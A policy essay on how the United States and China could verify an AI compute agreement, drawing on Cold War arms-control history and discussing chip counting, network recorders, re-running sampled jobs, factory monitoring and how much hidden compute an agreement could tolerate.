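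The countries didn't insist on equal limits in the interim agreement either. It allowed the Soviet Union about 1,600 launchers for intercontinental missiles and the United States 1,054, partly because the Americans had more bombers and could put several warheads on one missile. Many senators disliked the difference, and Congress asked the president not to accept lower limits for the United States in any future treaty. A president who accepted unequal limits or inspections for AI chips could face the same criticism.

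The 1972 approach would suit large AI data centres better than small ones. The United States and China could promise not to bury or disguise large cooling systems, and not to interfere with each other's satellites. They could also limit something visible to satellites, such as the cooling capacity of large sites. But American chips deliver more computing power per megawatt than Huawei's, so equal limits on cooling would currently favour the United States.

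### Why do some Americans oppose an agreement?

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that Beijing wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat. They say American courts would enforce an agreement at home, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies ignored it. In their view, China would also benefit from slowing everyone else down because it is behind in advanced models and chips. They compare the cheating they expect with Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty after the First World War and Soviet violations during the Cold War, and they accuse China of avoiding its obligations under trade agreements.

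Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, sees a more basic problem. He believes meaningful arms control between the United States and China is impossible because the United States wants to preserve the existing international order and China wants to change it.

The claim about enforcement has some force, since courts and reporters put more pressure on American companies than on Chinese ones. This is a good reason not to rely on promises, but a weaker argument against an agreement with inspections, because the United States could respond if it caught China cheating.

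The German example mainly shows the danger of failing to respond to violations. Dodge and Hochberg themselves say that other countries knew about Germany's violations and did nothing. Coe and Vaynman found that British and French officials thought the intrusive supervision of Germany's forces had worked while it lasted.

The Soviet Union was a closed country, and its record is mixed. In 1983 American satellites discovered a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, that violated the ABM Treaty. The Soviet government admitted the violation only in 1989, after six years of diplomacy. An article from the American Academy of Arts & Sciences argues that later Russian violations did not give Moscow a clear military advantage, partly because the United States kept checking and could respond in time.

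A timely response would be harder with AI. Daley points out that discovering a forbidden training run after the developer has finished and copied the model would provide "information, not a warning". The sceptics' argument here is stronger than their general claim about Chinese bad faith, because even excellent monitoring is of little use if the results come too late.

In a section they say the AI model Claude largely wrote, Dodge and Hochberg also argue that computing hours, the files that make up a model, and engineering talent are not "amenable to inspections or ceilings". The argument is mostly right about talent and model files, but inspectors can count chips. Their alternative is to deny China advanced chips through much stricter export controls, and they complain that officials enforce the existing ones badly. Stricter enforcement would require many of the same records of who owns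 chips and where they are that an agreement would need.

Other Americans would rather negotiate later, from a stronger position. *2028* (2026), a policy paper by the AI developer Anthropic, argues that stricter export controls and action against the copying of American models could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. Anthropic supports discussing AI safety with Chinese experts but says the prospects for these discussions are best when the United States has a large advantage. It argues that a close race could pressure companies in both countries to release models without proper testing. Trump has also said he is reluctant to add guardrails because he wants to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times.

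A large lead could give the United States more to offer, such as access to chips. But it could also make China less willing to reveal anything, since a weaker country has more to fear from a rival that knows its weaknesses. The United States was well ahead in nuclear weapons in 1955 and 1963, when the Soviet Union refused the inspections Washington wanted. The two countries agreed to limit missiles in 1972, when their forces were much closer. Satellites had also improved by then, so greater equality may not explain the agreement, but this history gives little support to the idea that a large lead makes a rival more cooperative.

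The country in the lead also has less reason to sign. Daley expects a country that thinks its lead could become permanent to resist monitoring, because an early warning would help the other catch up. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would put the same strict limits on training in both countries. They acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead and that secrets could leak, but they accept this because they think a race to build superhuman AI could lead to human extinction. People who consider that danger remote have much less reason to accept such a treaty.

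### What would worry China?

Chinese officials could argue, much as Khrushchev did in 1955, that the stronger country should reduce its forces before asking to inspect anyone else's. They have already made a similar argument about nuclear weapons. In July 2020 Fu Cong, then a senior arms-control diplomat, said China would gladly join talks with the United States and Russia if the United States first reduced its arsenal to China's level, which he did not expect it to do.

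Five American companies own about 14 million H100e, roughly five times the best estimate for China, even when that estimate includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. If the agreement only counted chips and didn't limit them, Beijing could see it as an inspection of the weaker side for the benefit of the stronger. China would, however, also get to count American chips. If that didn't satisfy Beijing, the two countries could add a limit that applied mainly to the larger fleet, but this would make it harder to win support for the agreement in Washington.

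China might also reasonably worry that a list of its data centres would help the United States attack them, given the American proposal to deter rivals by threatening sabotage. Wu Riqiang, a Chinese scholar of nuclear strategy, argued in 2013 that China's small nuclear force deters attack partly because an enemy can't be sure of destroying all of it. Hidden data centres might offer similar protection against sabotage.

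Satellites can already find the largest sites, so declaring them would reveal less than declaring small ones. The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged missile locations under the INF Treaty, even though each could have used the other's list to choose targets. An agreement could start with large sites and add smaller ones later, although the count would be less complete until then.

Espionage is a harder problem. Chinese inspectors could spy on American companies, but the United States has used inspectors in Iraq as cover for spying, and Chinese officials know it. Coe and Vaynman suggest having a third party inspect and report only whether each country is complying. This works only if both governments trust the third party to reveal violations and keep everything else secret, and the United Nations inspectors in Iraq could not stop the CIA from infiltrating their teams.

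Daley wants the inspected country to be able to check what inspectors collect, keep and pass on. He calls this "filterability", and doubts that anyone has shown it would work against a powerful state. Better AI could make the problem worse, because analysts could combine harmless-looking figures on power use and chip failures to work out when a laboratory is training a model. The inspected country could therefore become less willing to accept monitoring as the monitors improved. It would release less data, which would increase the other country's doubts and lead it to demand more access.

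Chinese officials are also suspicious of American chips themselves. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chips. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for exported chips to include location tracking, as well as claims that Nvidia could already track its chips or shut them down remotely. Nvidia said its chips had no such "backdoors". The lawmakers wanted tracking mainly to prevent smuggling, but Beijing would be unlikely to accept a feature that an American company had designed and might secretly control. Inspectors could avoid this problem by checking serial numbers instead.

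They would then find smuggled chips. An American amnesty for chips declared by a set date would persuade some owners to come forward. But members of Congress could fairly object that it rewarded smugglers, and Beijing might not trust it to survive the next election.

The United States might also have to make concessions if it wanted more inspections in China than it accepted at home. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the monitoring country rewards the other for complying. Washington could offer more chips or lower tariffs. Beijing might still reject a formally unequal agreement, given Xie's emphasis on equal standing. The two countries could avoid this by agreeing to the same inspection quota and setting it high enough to monitor the more closed country.

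In the earlier example, that would mean 14 inspections in each country, if careful rules cut the closed country's losses to 1.25 points per inspection. The chance of detecting a hidden cluster would be 82 per cent in the closed country and 91 per cent in the open one. The open country would receive seven more inspections than its rival needed. American companies would have to accept these extra inspections unless Chinese inspectors chose not to make them, as Soviet monitors in Utah chose not to use the imaging equipment that the INF Treaty allowed them.

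## Can technical checks make up for missing openness?

Human inspectors remember whatever they see, including things unrelated to the agreement. Engineers are trying to build checks that reveal as little as possible beyond whether a country is complying. With such checks, a company could prove a specific fact about its chips without opening its accounts or code.

In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) describes a basic exchange in which one party runs an agreed program on its own private data, and the other sees only the answer and evidence that the right program ran on the right data. Both can read the whole program beforehand. The UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have tried this on a small scale, and each kept its own data private.

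Many of these schemes use hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one letter of the file changes the hash completely, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file. Suppose a company gave inspectors a hash of its training records in January. If the inspectors gained access to the records in June, they could recalculate the hash to check whether the company had altered anything since January, but until then they would know nothing about the contents.

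### How would the checks work?

| Check | What goes in | What comes out | What the parties must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location by secret key | A random number sent to the chip | A signed reply and the time it took | That nobody has copied the key |
| Counting and sealing | A list of chips and access to the hall | A count, and a warning if chips move | Inspectors, cameras and seals |
| Recording network traffic | All data entering or leaving a group of chips | Hashes of the data | The recorder, and that data has no other way out |
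| Re-running samples | Records of randomly chosen jobs | Pass or fail | The computer that repeats the jobs |

Location keys and counting could support a limit on how many chips a company holds. The other two checks matter mainly if an agreement also limits what companies do with their chips.

To check a chip's location, a server at a known place sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it, and the server times the reply. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond through optical fibre, so a chip that replies within 2 milliseconds can be at most 200 kilometres away. A slow network can make a chip seem further away than it is, but not nearer.

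The weak point is the chip's key, because if someone copied it into a small device near Horinger, the device could answer location checks in place of a chip that was somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart consider this the main security problem, and an owner with physical access to the chip has plenty of time to try to extract the key. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognising each chip by its physical characteristics instead. Their method identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

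Counting chips in a declared hall needs no new technology, and Scher and Thiergart think it could begin immediately. Inspectors would also install cameras to make sure that no chips left. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could also visit during construction to look for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do. Seals would help, but Cankaya doubts that they could defeat a capable state by themselves. His design in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assumes continuous monitoring by cameras, sensors or guards.

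A network recorder sits on the cable that connects a group of chips to the outside world. It calculates hashes of the passing data and sends only those to the other country. The company keeps the data and can recalculate every hash to confirm that the recorder sent nothing else. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a recorder for a data centre's main outside link. The German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse has used 60 similar devices to capture and time-stamp trading traffic in Frankfurt.

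A company might try to bypass the recorder by sending data through radio signals or power lines. Cankaya thinks engineers could keep such leaks below kilobits per second, though not at zero. At one kilobit per second, smuggling out a model with a trillion 8-bit parameters would take about 250 years (8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 1,000 bits per second). A leak at that rate could still carry dozens of words per second, so the limit would not stop someone from secretly using a model already inside.

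Training is harder to monitor this way because the chips exchange far more data with each other than with the outside world. Recorders would have to enclose a whole training cluster or tap its fast internal cables. Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting the cables instead. A group of 128 chips could have fast connections within the group and slow ones to everything else. The group could then run a model that answers users' questions, but it could not join efficiently in a large training run.

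To re-run a sample, the inspecting country chooses some of the recorded hashes at random. The company then feeds the matching data and the model into a sealed computer, which repeats the job and compares the results. If a fraction *p* of the jobs were not what the company claimed, the chance that *n* random checks would catch at least one is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a company falsely describes 1 per cent of its jobs, inspectors who sample 300 jobs have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false description. If it falsely describes 0.1 per cent, they need to sample about 3,000 for the same chance. The required sample size does not depend on how many jobs the company ran, so inspectors could check a huge data centre with as many samples as a small one.

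An honest company could still fail a check, because chips round numbers differently depending on the order in which they add them. To get an exact match, the company would have to record details such as the type of chip, the software and how many requests it processed together. A dishonest company might pass by inventing results for work it never did, and Baker and colleagues think preventing this would require further tests.

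Re-running also cannot show that a company declared all its work. A power meter could help. If Halden's declared jobs explained only 60 per cent of the electricity its chips used, inspectors could ask about the rest. But *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) points out that a meter cannot confirm that the declared work took place, so inspectors would need both methods.

The two countries would also have to agree on who supplies and controls the sealed computer. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspecting country supply and operate it, while the inspected country controls the building and everything that leaves. Cankaya would use at least three machines from different suppliers, with one trusted by the United States, one by China and one by a third party. Nothing would leave until all three agreed. The installation might fit in three server racks.

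Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation is correct without revealing the private data in it, may eventually replace the sealed computer, but they are still slow to produce. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on an Nvidia A100 to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens (short pieces of text). The pass itself would take about half a second.

### Why does it matter who designed the chip?

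A location key is part of the chip, so it is only as reliable as the company that designed the chip. Many chips have a feature called secure boot, which lets them run only approved system software, and the designer usually decides what to approve. Google operates most of its TPUs itself, and Huawei runs Ascends in its own data centres. If Beijing relied on a TPU's security features, it would be trusting Google to report on itself, and Washington would have the same problem with Huawei.

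When another company owns Nvidia chips, Nvidia's independence from the owner makes the chips' reports more credible only to a government that trusts Nvidia. Washington might give some weight to reports from Alibaba's Nvidia chips, because Alibaba did not design them and cannot easily change their approved software. The same is true of Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre. But Beijing, which has already questioned Nvidia about tracking features, would have little reason to trust those reports, and even less if the chips belonged to Microsoft.

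Close inspection might not make up for missing openness. Cankaya classifies any processor that the inspecting country did not make as "always untrusted, even if inspected". He cites researchers who sabotaged a chip without adding circuits, by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon. The change was almost impossible to find, even with an electron microscope.

Commercial security features have also failed against opponents much weaker than states. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high certification, according to Baker and colleagues. If the features on 4 million H100s proved flawed, replacing the chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says built-in reporting on AI chips still needs research before governments could rely on it.

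Many researchers therefore favour devices outside the chips. These can be much simpler than an AI chip, and engineers can add them to existing data centres. Both countries could use the same published design, oversee its manufacture and take random samples apart. Harack and colleagues propose installing such devices in data centres and building a separate data centre, which both countries would verify, to run the checks.

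Re-running work from a Huawei data centre might still require an Ascend chip, since other chips may round numbers differently. Imitating an AI chip in software could cost about 10,000 times as much as using the real one. Cankaya suggests having a small, trusted computer control the Ascend. The computer would send the chip the inputs but not Huawei's claimed answer, so a rigged chip could not simply return that answer.

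In July 2025 Baker and colleagues set out six layers of verification. They intend each layer to be able to verify an agreement by itself if fully developed, so that several together would give redundancy:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that record network traffic
- sensors that measure power use and other physical signals, combined with re-running work
- whistleblower programmes
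- interviews with staff
- national intelligence.

Only the built-in features require trust in the AI chip's designer. Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence depend on people, and could start soonest. Developers named 287 contributors to GPT-4 and 1,254 to Gemini, so a violation might have many witnesses, though AI could reduce the number of staff a project needs. But a closed government can make talking very dangerous, as Chinese secrecy laws show. The methods that are ready now therefore work worst in China, where outsiders know least, and the devices that could compensate for its secrecy are still experimental.

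### How ready are the devices, and do governments want them?

Engineers have begun testing parts of these systems on real hardware. Amodo, a British engineering firm, describes its pilot in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The pilot combines network recorders with re-running on one rack of Nvidia H200s. The start-up Lucid Computing is testing checks on racks of H100 servers, while a government-funded team tries to defeat them and publishes its results, including the failures. Both set-ups are tiny compared with a site like Horinger.

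Cankaya wants the complete system to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the chips it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. He hopes engineers can install it within weeks or months, using mostly existing components. But nobody has built one of its main parts, a device with fixed circuits that removes hidden messages from network traffic. The design also does not settle how to install the recorders securely or how to tell cheating from a fault.

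Harack thinks existing privacy features in Nvidia chips are good enough to begin checking commercial AI, but not to protect state secrets from the United States or China. He expects a more robust system to take a few years. Daley recommends that both countries test equipment before their negotiating positions harden. He cites an international group of scientists who spent two decades developing methods that the nuclear test-ban treaty later adopted, and warns that AI is moving too fast for this work to take that long.

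There is some interest in working together. On 24 November 2026, Shih and colleagues, a group of twelve Chinese, American and European authors, published a joint paper on verifying AI agreements. They describe three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. They say the methods vary in maturity. Among the checks above, inspector visits fit most naturally under oversight, re-running work under proof, and recorders installed in data centres under infrastructure.

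Their joint authorship shows that specialists from both countries can discuss verification in detail and agree on a common framework, but not that either government would accept inspectors or recorders. The authors call for more engagement with public authorities.

Officials have been more cautious. Beijing announced the new AI dialogue as a formal result of the leaders' May 2026 summit, but Washington at first issued no matching statement, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. At least eight Chinese bodies have a stake in AI, including the internet regulator and the army, but the Asia Society finds that none has clear authority to assess the risks of the most advanced models. American engineers offering to test a network recorder might therefore not know which body to ask. On 28 July, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the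 US government to support tools for controlling the pace of AI development, according to Amodo, which builds such tools.

### Could monitors follow chips from the factory?

Even perfect devices would check only the chips they were attached to. A recorder at Horinger could reveal an undeclared training run there, but not a second data centre in a disused factory. Baker and colleagues point out that a determined cheat will choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to catch. If inspectors had a 95 per cent chance of finding false records at declared sites but a 20 per cent chance of finding a hidden site, they would have only about a 20 per cent chance of catching such a cheat.

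Technical checks can replace trust when it comes to declared chips, but they cannot reveal undeclared ones unless someone tracks production. Koopmanschap and Barten propose following every new AI chip from the factory, through packaging, to a monitored data centre. If this worked, governments would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began, because no new ones could disappear afterwards. Baker and colleagues propose checking random samples of chips from manufacture until destruction.

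*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests that monitors at a factory could check that it did not exceed a production limit or make unauthorised designs. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would stop production wherever monitors could not track it. It also acknowledges that it can be hard to tell what a chip does by looking at it from the outside. A crate leaving SMIC might contain parts for phones or for Ascend AI chips, so monitors would have to open some crates and test the parts inside.

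China would probably refuse to let American monitors work inside SMIC. The monitors could learn how many of its chips fail and which foreign machines it depends on, and Washington could use that information to tighten export controls. International inspectors have worked at a Chinese uranium enrichment plant, but the United States was not trying to stop China from enriching uranium.

Beijing might be more willing to accept monitors at the exits of the plants that package Ascend chips, since the monitors would not see how SMIC made the processors. They would learn how many Ascends China produced, which a full declaration would reveal anyway. But SMIC's unpackaged processors could go to a secret packaging plant, so monitors would also need a count of what left SMIC and similar access to the factories that Huawei is equipping for itself.

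The United States would have similar worries about TSMC's plant in Arizona. TSMC's methods are more advanced than SMIC's, so a Chinese monitor could learn more useful secrets there. The plant also handles confidential designs from American customers. Washington might accept monitors at the gate, as it did in Utah, but TSMC and its customers would still have reason to resist.

Monitors in Arizona would also see only a small part of the American supply, because TSMC makes most of its advanced chips in Taiwan. Beijing claims Taiwan as its territory, and the Taiwanese government would be very unlikely to admit Chinese officials to its most important factories. Beijing might also object to an agreement that treated Taiwan as a separate party. Inspectors from other countries could perhaps do the work, if both governments trusted them. If the two countries exchanged access only to SMIC and the Arizona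 plant, the United States could count a much larger share of China's domestically made chips than China could count of America's supply.

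## How much hidden compute could an agreement tolerate?

Some chips would escape any combination of inspectors, recorders and factory monitors. An agreement therefore needs a standard for how much undetected cheating it can tolerate. American officials faced the same problem with nuclear weapons in the 1970s.

### Where did "adequate" verification come from?

Their answer was adequate verification. A treaty met this standard if the United States would detect any violation large enough to matter in time to respond, even if it missed smaller ones. President Nixon used the term in his instructions to the negotiators of the 1972 missile agreements, according to *The politics of verification*, a 1985 study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Congress wrote the term into law in 1977. The House of Representatives had suggested "effective", but the Senate thought "adequate"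 was less ambiguous.

Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, told senators that the Soviet Union was in a "double bind". Cheating small enough to stay hidden would not change the military balance, and the United States would discover anything larger in time to respond. His argument works only if the smallest violation that matters is bigger than the largest one that can stay hidden.

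*SALT II* (1979), a Mershon Center paper by Thomas Milburn and Kenneth Watman, defines verification as adequate if a potential cheat thinks timely discovery is likely enough to deter them. After the initial research, a new Soviet weapon would have to go through development, testing, production and deployment. Even if the United States had only a 50 per cent chance of noticing each stage, the chance of missing all four would be 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent. The process would also take at least ten years, which would leave plenty of time to respond.

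A secret AI cluster would give monitors fewer chances to detect it. Its owner would have to obtain the chips, build and power a site, and train a model, which might take only three months. If monitors had the same 50 per cent chance of detecting it at each of these three stages, the owner would escape notice 12.5 per cent of the time.

Critics of adequate verification wanted a stricter standard. One senator asked Brown how his wife would react if told he had been "adequately faithful", and Brown replied that it would depend on the alternative. Some critics argued that tolerating small violations would encourage larger ones. Others wanted proof that the Soviet Union was hiding nothing, which SIPRI considers impossible in principle.

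The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* raised the more practical objection that the standard had failed on its own terms, because Soviet violations had continued and were often militarily significant. One of its examples was the SS-25 missile, which it said broke the 1979 SALT II treaty.

The Reagan administration changed the word to "effective", but the standard stayed much the same. In a December 1987 speech reproduced in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988), Reagan's arms adviser Paul Nitze said the INF Treaty would let the United States detect militarily significant violations in time to respond. He admitted that the Soviet Union might hide a missile. Only inspections anywhere at any time could offer hope of ruling that out, and the United States did not want to give Soviet inspectors the same right. But he argued that hidden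 missiles would be little use if the Soviet Union could not test them, train their crews or maintain their bases without being noticed.

This reassurance doesn't apply well to AI, because a developer can train and test a model in one building and then copy it elsewhere.

There is also no objective answer to how likely detection has to be. SIPRI points out that a government worried about cheating might want a 90 per cent chance of detecting a secret nuclear test, while a 30 per cent chance might be enough to deter the other side from trying one.

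### How large a training run could a hidden site perform?

The number of operations a hidden site could perform is:

operations = number of H100e × 10¹⁵ per second × share of top speed achieved × seconds

Running at 40 per cent of their top speed for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), 100,000 hidden H100e would perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and 10,000 would perform about 3 × 10²⁵. These estimates are conservative, because Epoch AI rates the H100 at nearly twice that top speed in 8-bit arithmetic.

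Whether such a run would matter depends on the limit the agreement sets. Koopmanschap and Barten compare several proposed limits. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues) would ban those above 10²⁵. ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues) and *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre) set the limit at 10²⁷.

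| Proposed ban | Time for 100,000 H100e to reach it | Time for 10,000 H100e to reach it | H100e needed to reach it in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (Scher and colleagues) | 7 hours | 3 days | 320 |
| 10²⁵ (Al Ramiah and colleagues) | 3 days | 29 days | 3,200 |
| 10²⁷ (Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre) | 289 days | 8 years | 320,000 |

A secret site with 100,000 H100e would defeat the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose. In 90 days it could do 300 times as much training as their limit allows. They set the limit low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. It is below the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations that they say went into DeepSeek's R1, an amount the hidden site could match in 28 hours.

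Under a limit of 10²⁷ operations, the same site would do less than a third of what any developer could do openly. An agreement could probably tolerate that, but not indefinitely, since the site would reach the limit if it stayed hidden for ten months. A developer could also train a model openly up to the limit and then continue in secret, exceeding it by 30 per cent after 90 days. Some proposals limit speed as well as total operations. Miotti and colleagues would ban speeds above 10¹⁹ operations per second, which 10,000 H100e can reach, and Aguirre would ban those above 10²⁰, which 100,000 can reach.

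The limit also determines how much time monitors have. Suppose they have a 30 per cent chance of finding the site with 100,000 H100e in any 90-day period. The site would take 289 days to reach 10²⁷ operations, so their chance of finding it before then is 1 − 0.7^(289/90), or about 68 per cent. The chance falls to about 1 per cent for a limit of 10²⁵ and 0.1 per cent for 10²⁴.

Brown's double bind therefore mostly holds for the highest limit but not for the lowest. To break a 10²⁷ limit in 90 days, a cheat would need more than three times the 100,000 H100e that Koopmanschap and Barten think would be hard to hide. To break a 10²⁴ limit, it would need only about 320 H100e, which could fit in an ordinary building with ordinary cooling.

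Better algorithms reduce the amount of hidden computing power an agreement can tolerate. If the number of operations needed to build an equally capable model fell by two-thirds each year (a hypothetical rate), a limit of 10²⁷ operations would have to fall to about 10²⁶ after two years to prevent the same models. The number of chips needed to exceed the limit in 90 days would fall from 320,000 to about 36,000, which a government might be able to hide, and to about 4,000 after four years.

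Koopmanschap and Barten call the limit at which a policy stops working its "enforcement breaking point", and they expect the search for hidden chips to reach it first. Scher and colleagues propose restricting research into better algorithms to slow the decline, but monitors would then have to check what researchers were doing as well as where the chips were. Daley adds that some models improve when they use more computation on each answer, so a developer might gain dangerous abilities without a new training run.

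### How does a hidden site compare with an error in a declaration?

The same 100,000 H100e would be about 9 per cent of the 1.12 million that Epoch AI attributed to Chinese owners at the end of 2025, but only 2 per cent of the 4.98 million it attributed to Google. If Washington's declaration understated Google's fleet by 2 per cent, it would leave out as much computing power as a secret Chinese site of that size. Epoch AI's Chinese total excludes smuggled and rented chips. The site would be less than 4 per cent of ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million H100e, which includes both.

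These estimates are nearly a year old, and the American fleets have grown quickly since. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equal to 2 million H100e and twice the computing power it shipped in the second quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If Google kept 80 per cent of the TPUs from those two quarters, its fleet had passed 7 million H100e by the end of September. The hidden site would then be about 1.4 per cent of Google's fleet and equal to less than five days of TPU shipments. China's stock has grown too, and if Huawei produces the 0.88 million H100e that Epoch AI forecasts for 2026, the site would be about 5 per cent of that stock by the end of the year.

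Public estimates are far too imprecise to reveal an omission of that size in either country:

| Source of uncertainty | Size (H100e) | Equivalent number of 100,000-H100e sites |
|---|---|---|
| One percentage point in the share of China's chips that ChinaTalk assumes are running | 186,000 on average | 2 |
| Chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 | 1.3 million | 13 |
| Google DeepMind's computing power at the end of 2025 | 1.5 million | 15 |
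| Google's fleet at the end of 2025 | 1.6 million | 16 |

The sizes are the widths of Epoch AI's 90 per cent intervals, except in the row on running chips. An honest disagreement about which chips to count could matter as much. Epoch AI estimates that 69 per cent of Google's fleet was running at the end of 2025, so a declaration of running chips would be about 1.5 million H100e lower than one of all the chips Google had received.

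The two governments would have to decide whether to limit errors by percentage or by number of chips. If each country's declaration could be wrong by 5 per cent, the five largest American owners, with about 14 million H100e between them, could leave out 700,000, while Chinese owners, with 1.12 million, could leave out 56,000. If each country could instead leave out 100,000 H100e, the American declaration would have to be accurate to within 0.7 per cent and the Chinese one to within 9 per cent.

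A fixed number of chips makes more sense for a limit on training runs, because 100,000 chips can do the same training in either country. A percentage might make more sense for an agreement meant to preserve the balance between the two countries. Either way, Beijing can reasonably answer the complaint that it discloses too little by pointing out that small errors in the American figures matter more because American fleets are so large.

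Even a small percentage can be hard to defend in public. SIPRI describes a proposed ban on making nuclear material for weapons that was considered adequately verifiable if monitors could detect secret production of more than 10 per cent of the American stockpile over ten years. But 1 per cent of the stockpile a year was enough for at least 1,000 nuclear weapons. Brown warned that a president who called this adequate would probably end up on the front page of the New York Times. A president who accepted that China might be hiding 100,000 AI chips would face similar criticism, even though they would be only about 0.5 per cent of the world total at the end of 2025.

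### Which designs could cope with unequal openness?

Washington could ask for more inspections in China than it accepted at home, which would spare American companies some visits, but Beijing would expect something in return. A former American negotiator quoted by SIPRI said that Soviet officials treated every verification provision as a concession to the United States, which had to compensate them for it.

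A common formula might be easier to accept than two different quotas. For example, each country could receive one inspection for every 100,000 H100e of uncertainty about its chips. On current public estimates, China would receive about 30 inspections based on ChinaTalk's range, and the United States would receive about 26 based on Epoch AI's intervals for Google and Meta alone. The formula would give both governments a reason to release better figures, but they would first have to agree on whose estimates to use. American companies might also object to the number of inspections.

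An agreement could also start with a high limit on training compute and lower it as monitors learn more. To stop a cheater from exceeding it, the limit must be higher than the number of operations that hidden chips could perform before monitors found them. If the largest plausible hidden stock was 300,000 H100e and monitors needed 90 days to find it, the lowest useful limit would be about 9 × 10²⁶ operations. If chip tracking and inspections reduced that stock to 30,000, the limit could fall to 9 × 10²⁵.

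Both governments would gain time to test their methods, and companies could continue most of their work at first. People who think current training is dangerous would object that the early limits allowed too much of it. A country that wanted to keep training large models would also have a reason to stay opaque, since better information would lead to a tighter limit. The governments could prevent this by agreeing that the limit would fall on a fixed schedule unless both voted to delay it. They would need a body with the power to change the limit quickly. Scher and colleagues propose an executive council with only the United States and China as initial members.

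Scher and colleagues also propose moving chips into monitored sites and banning groups of more than 16 H100e anywhere else. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a group of chips that small could not easily break the limit by itself. Inspectors who found a larger group outside a monitored site would not have to prove what its owner had used it for. At the monitored sites, officials could cut the power to all the chips at once if other checks failed.

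Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only one includes moving chips into monitored sites. It would help whichever government knew less about the other's chips, currently probably the United States. Cloud companies could perhaps keep their largest data centres and admit monitors to them, but universities and small firms would have to give up control of modest clusters. Both armed forces would object to foreign supervision of their chips. The proposal would need a nearly complete count at the start, and smuggled chips would be the hardest to bring in. Better methods for training over slow connections could also let a cheat combine many groups of 16 chips.

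Coe and Vaynman suggest that an outside inspectorate could report only whether each country was complying. Daley proposes a technical secretariat that the two governments would run together. It would compare records of chip use with inventories and ask for access if the records did not match. The governments could instead give the job to staff from other countries.

An inspectorate could also protect its findings from political pressure at home. During the talks that led to the 1972 agreements, Henry Kissinger pressed American intelligence analysts for figures that would help him negotiate, according to SIPRI. A newspaper clipping in the CIA file reports that in 1988 senior Pentagon officials allegedly asked their intelligence chief to lower his estimate of SS-20 missiles, of which the Soviet Union had declared 650.

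A separate inspectorate would particularly help countries such as Malaysia, which host chips for both sides but have little power to check either. But intelligence agencies would hesitate to share secret evidence with it, and the White House has warned against "global governance" of AI. The inspectorate would also need an agreed way to handle ambiguous evidence. Daley suggests testing the most likely methods of cheating in advance, then publishing the conclusions and their uncertainty while keeping the details secret.

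Inspectors could begin with public estimates of both countries' chips and ask each government to correct them, without waiting for China to volunteer figures. In the missile talks, Soviet negotiators were similarly willing to use American figures for Soviet forces, so that their military officers did not have to reveal the real numbers in front of Soviet civilian diplomats. China would have little reason to correct an estimate of its chips that was too low, so inspectors would still have to check it.

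The two governments could also put off counting chips and begin with incident reports or shared testing methods. They have already agreed to open an incident channel and have discussed testing. Both would get earlier warning of accidents without revealing where their chips were. Companies might resist reporting embarrassing failures, and people who want binding limits might fear that talks about incidents would replace those limits. The governments still need to define an incident for the channel, and each would need a way to learn of incidents at its own companies.

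Daley suggests a more ambitious version, in which each country would declare large training runs in advance but could still carry them out. Monitors would have to check for undeclared runs, which would bring back much of the problem of hidden chips. However, a missed run would do less damage than under a ban, because the other country would lose a warning rather than its only protection.

Starting by exchanging information could avoid the Cold War argument over whether inspections or disarmament should come first. A Soviet ambassador compared the American approach to arguing about how to store a bearskin while the bear was still in the woods. Incident reports would give the two governments some practice in working together but would reveal little about either country's chips. SIPRI doubts that verification can improve political relations much, because politics usually affects verification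 far more than verification affects politics.

### Does unequal openness block an agreement or set its terms?

Some people think the difference in openness makes any agreement too dangerous. They are right only if China could hide enough chips to gain an important advantage. Beijing must also refuse the inspections and production records that would reduce that number, or monitors must learn of violations too late to respond. Some opponents also assume that Beijing would cheat whenever it could, but if the other conditions hold, the mere possibility of undetected cheating might be enough to stop Washington from signing.

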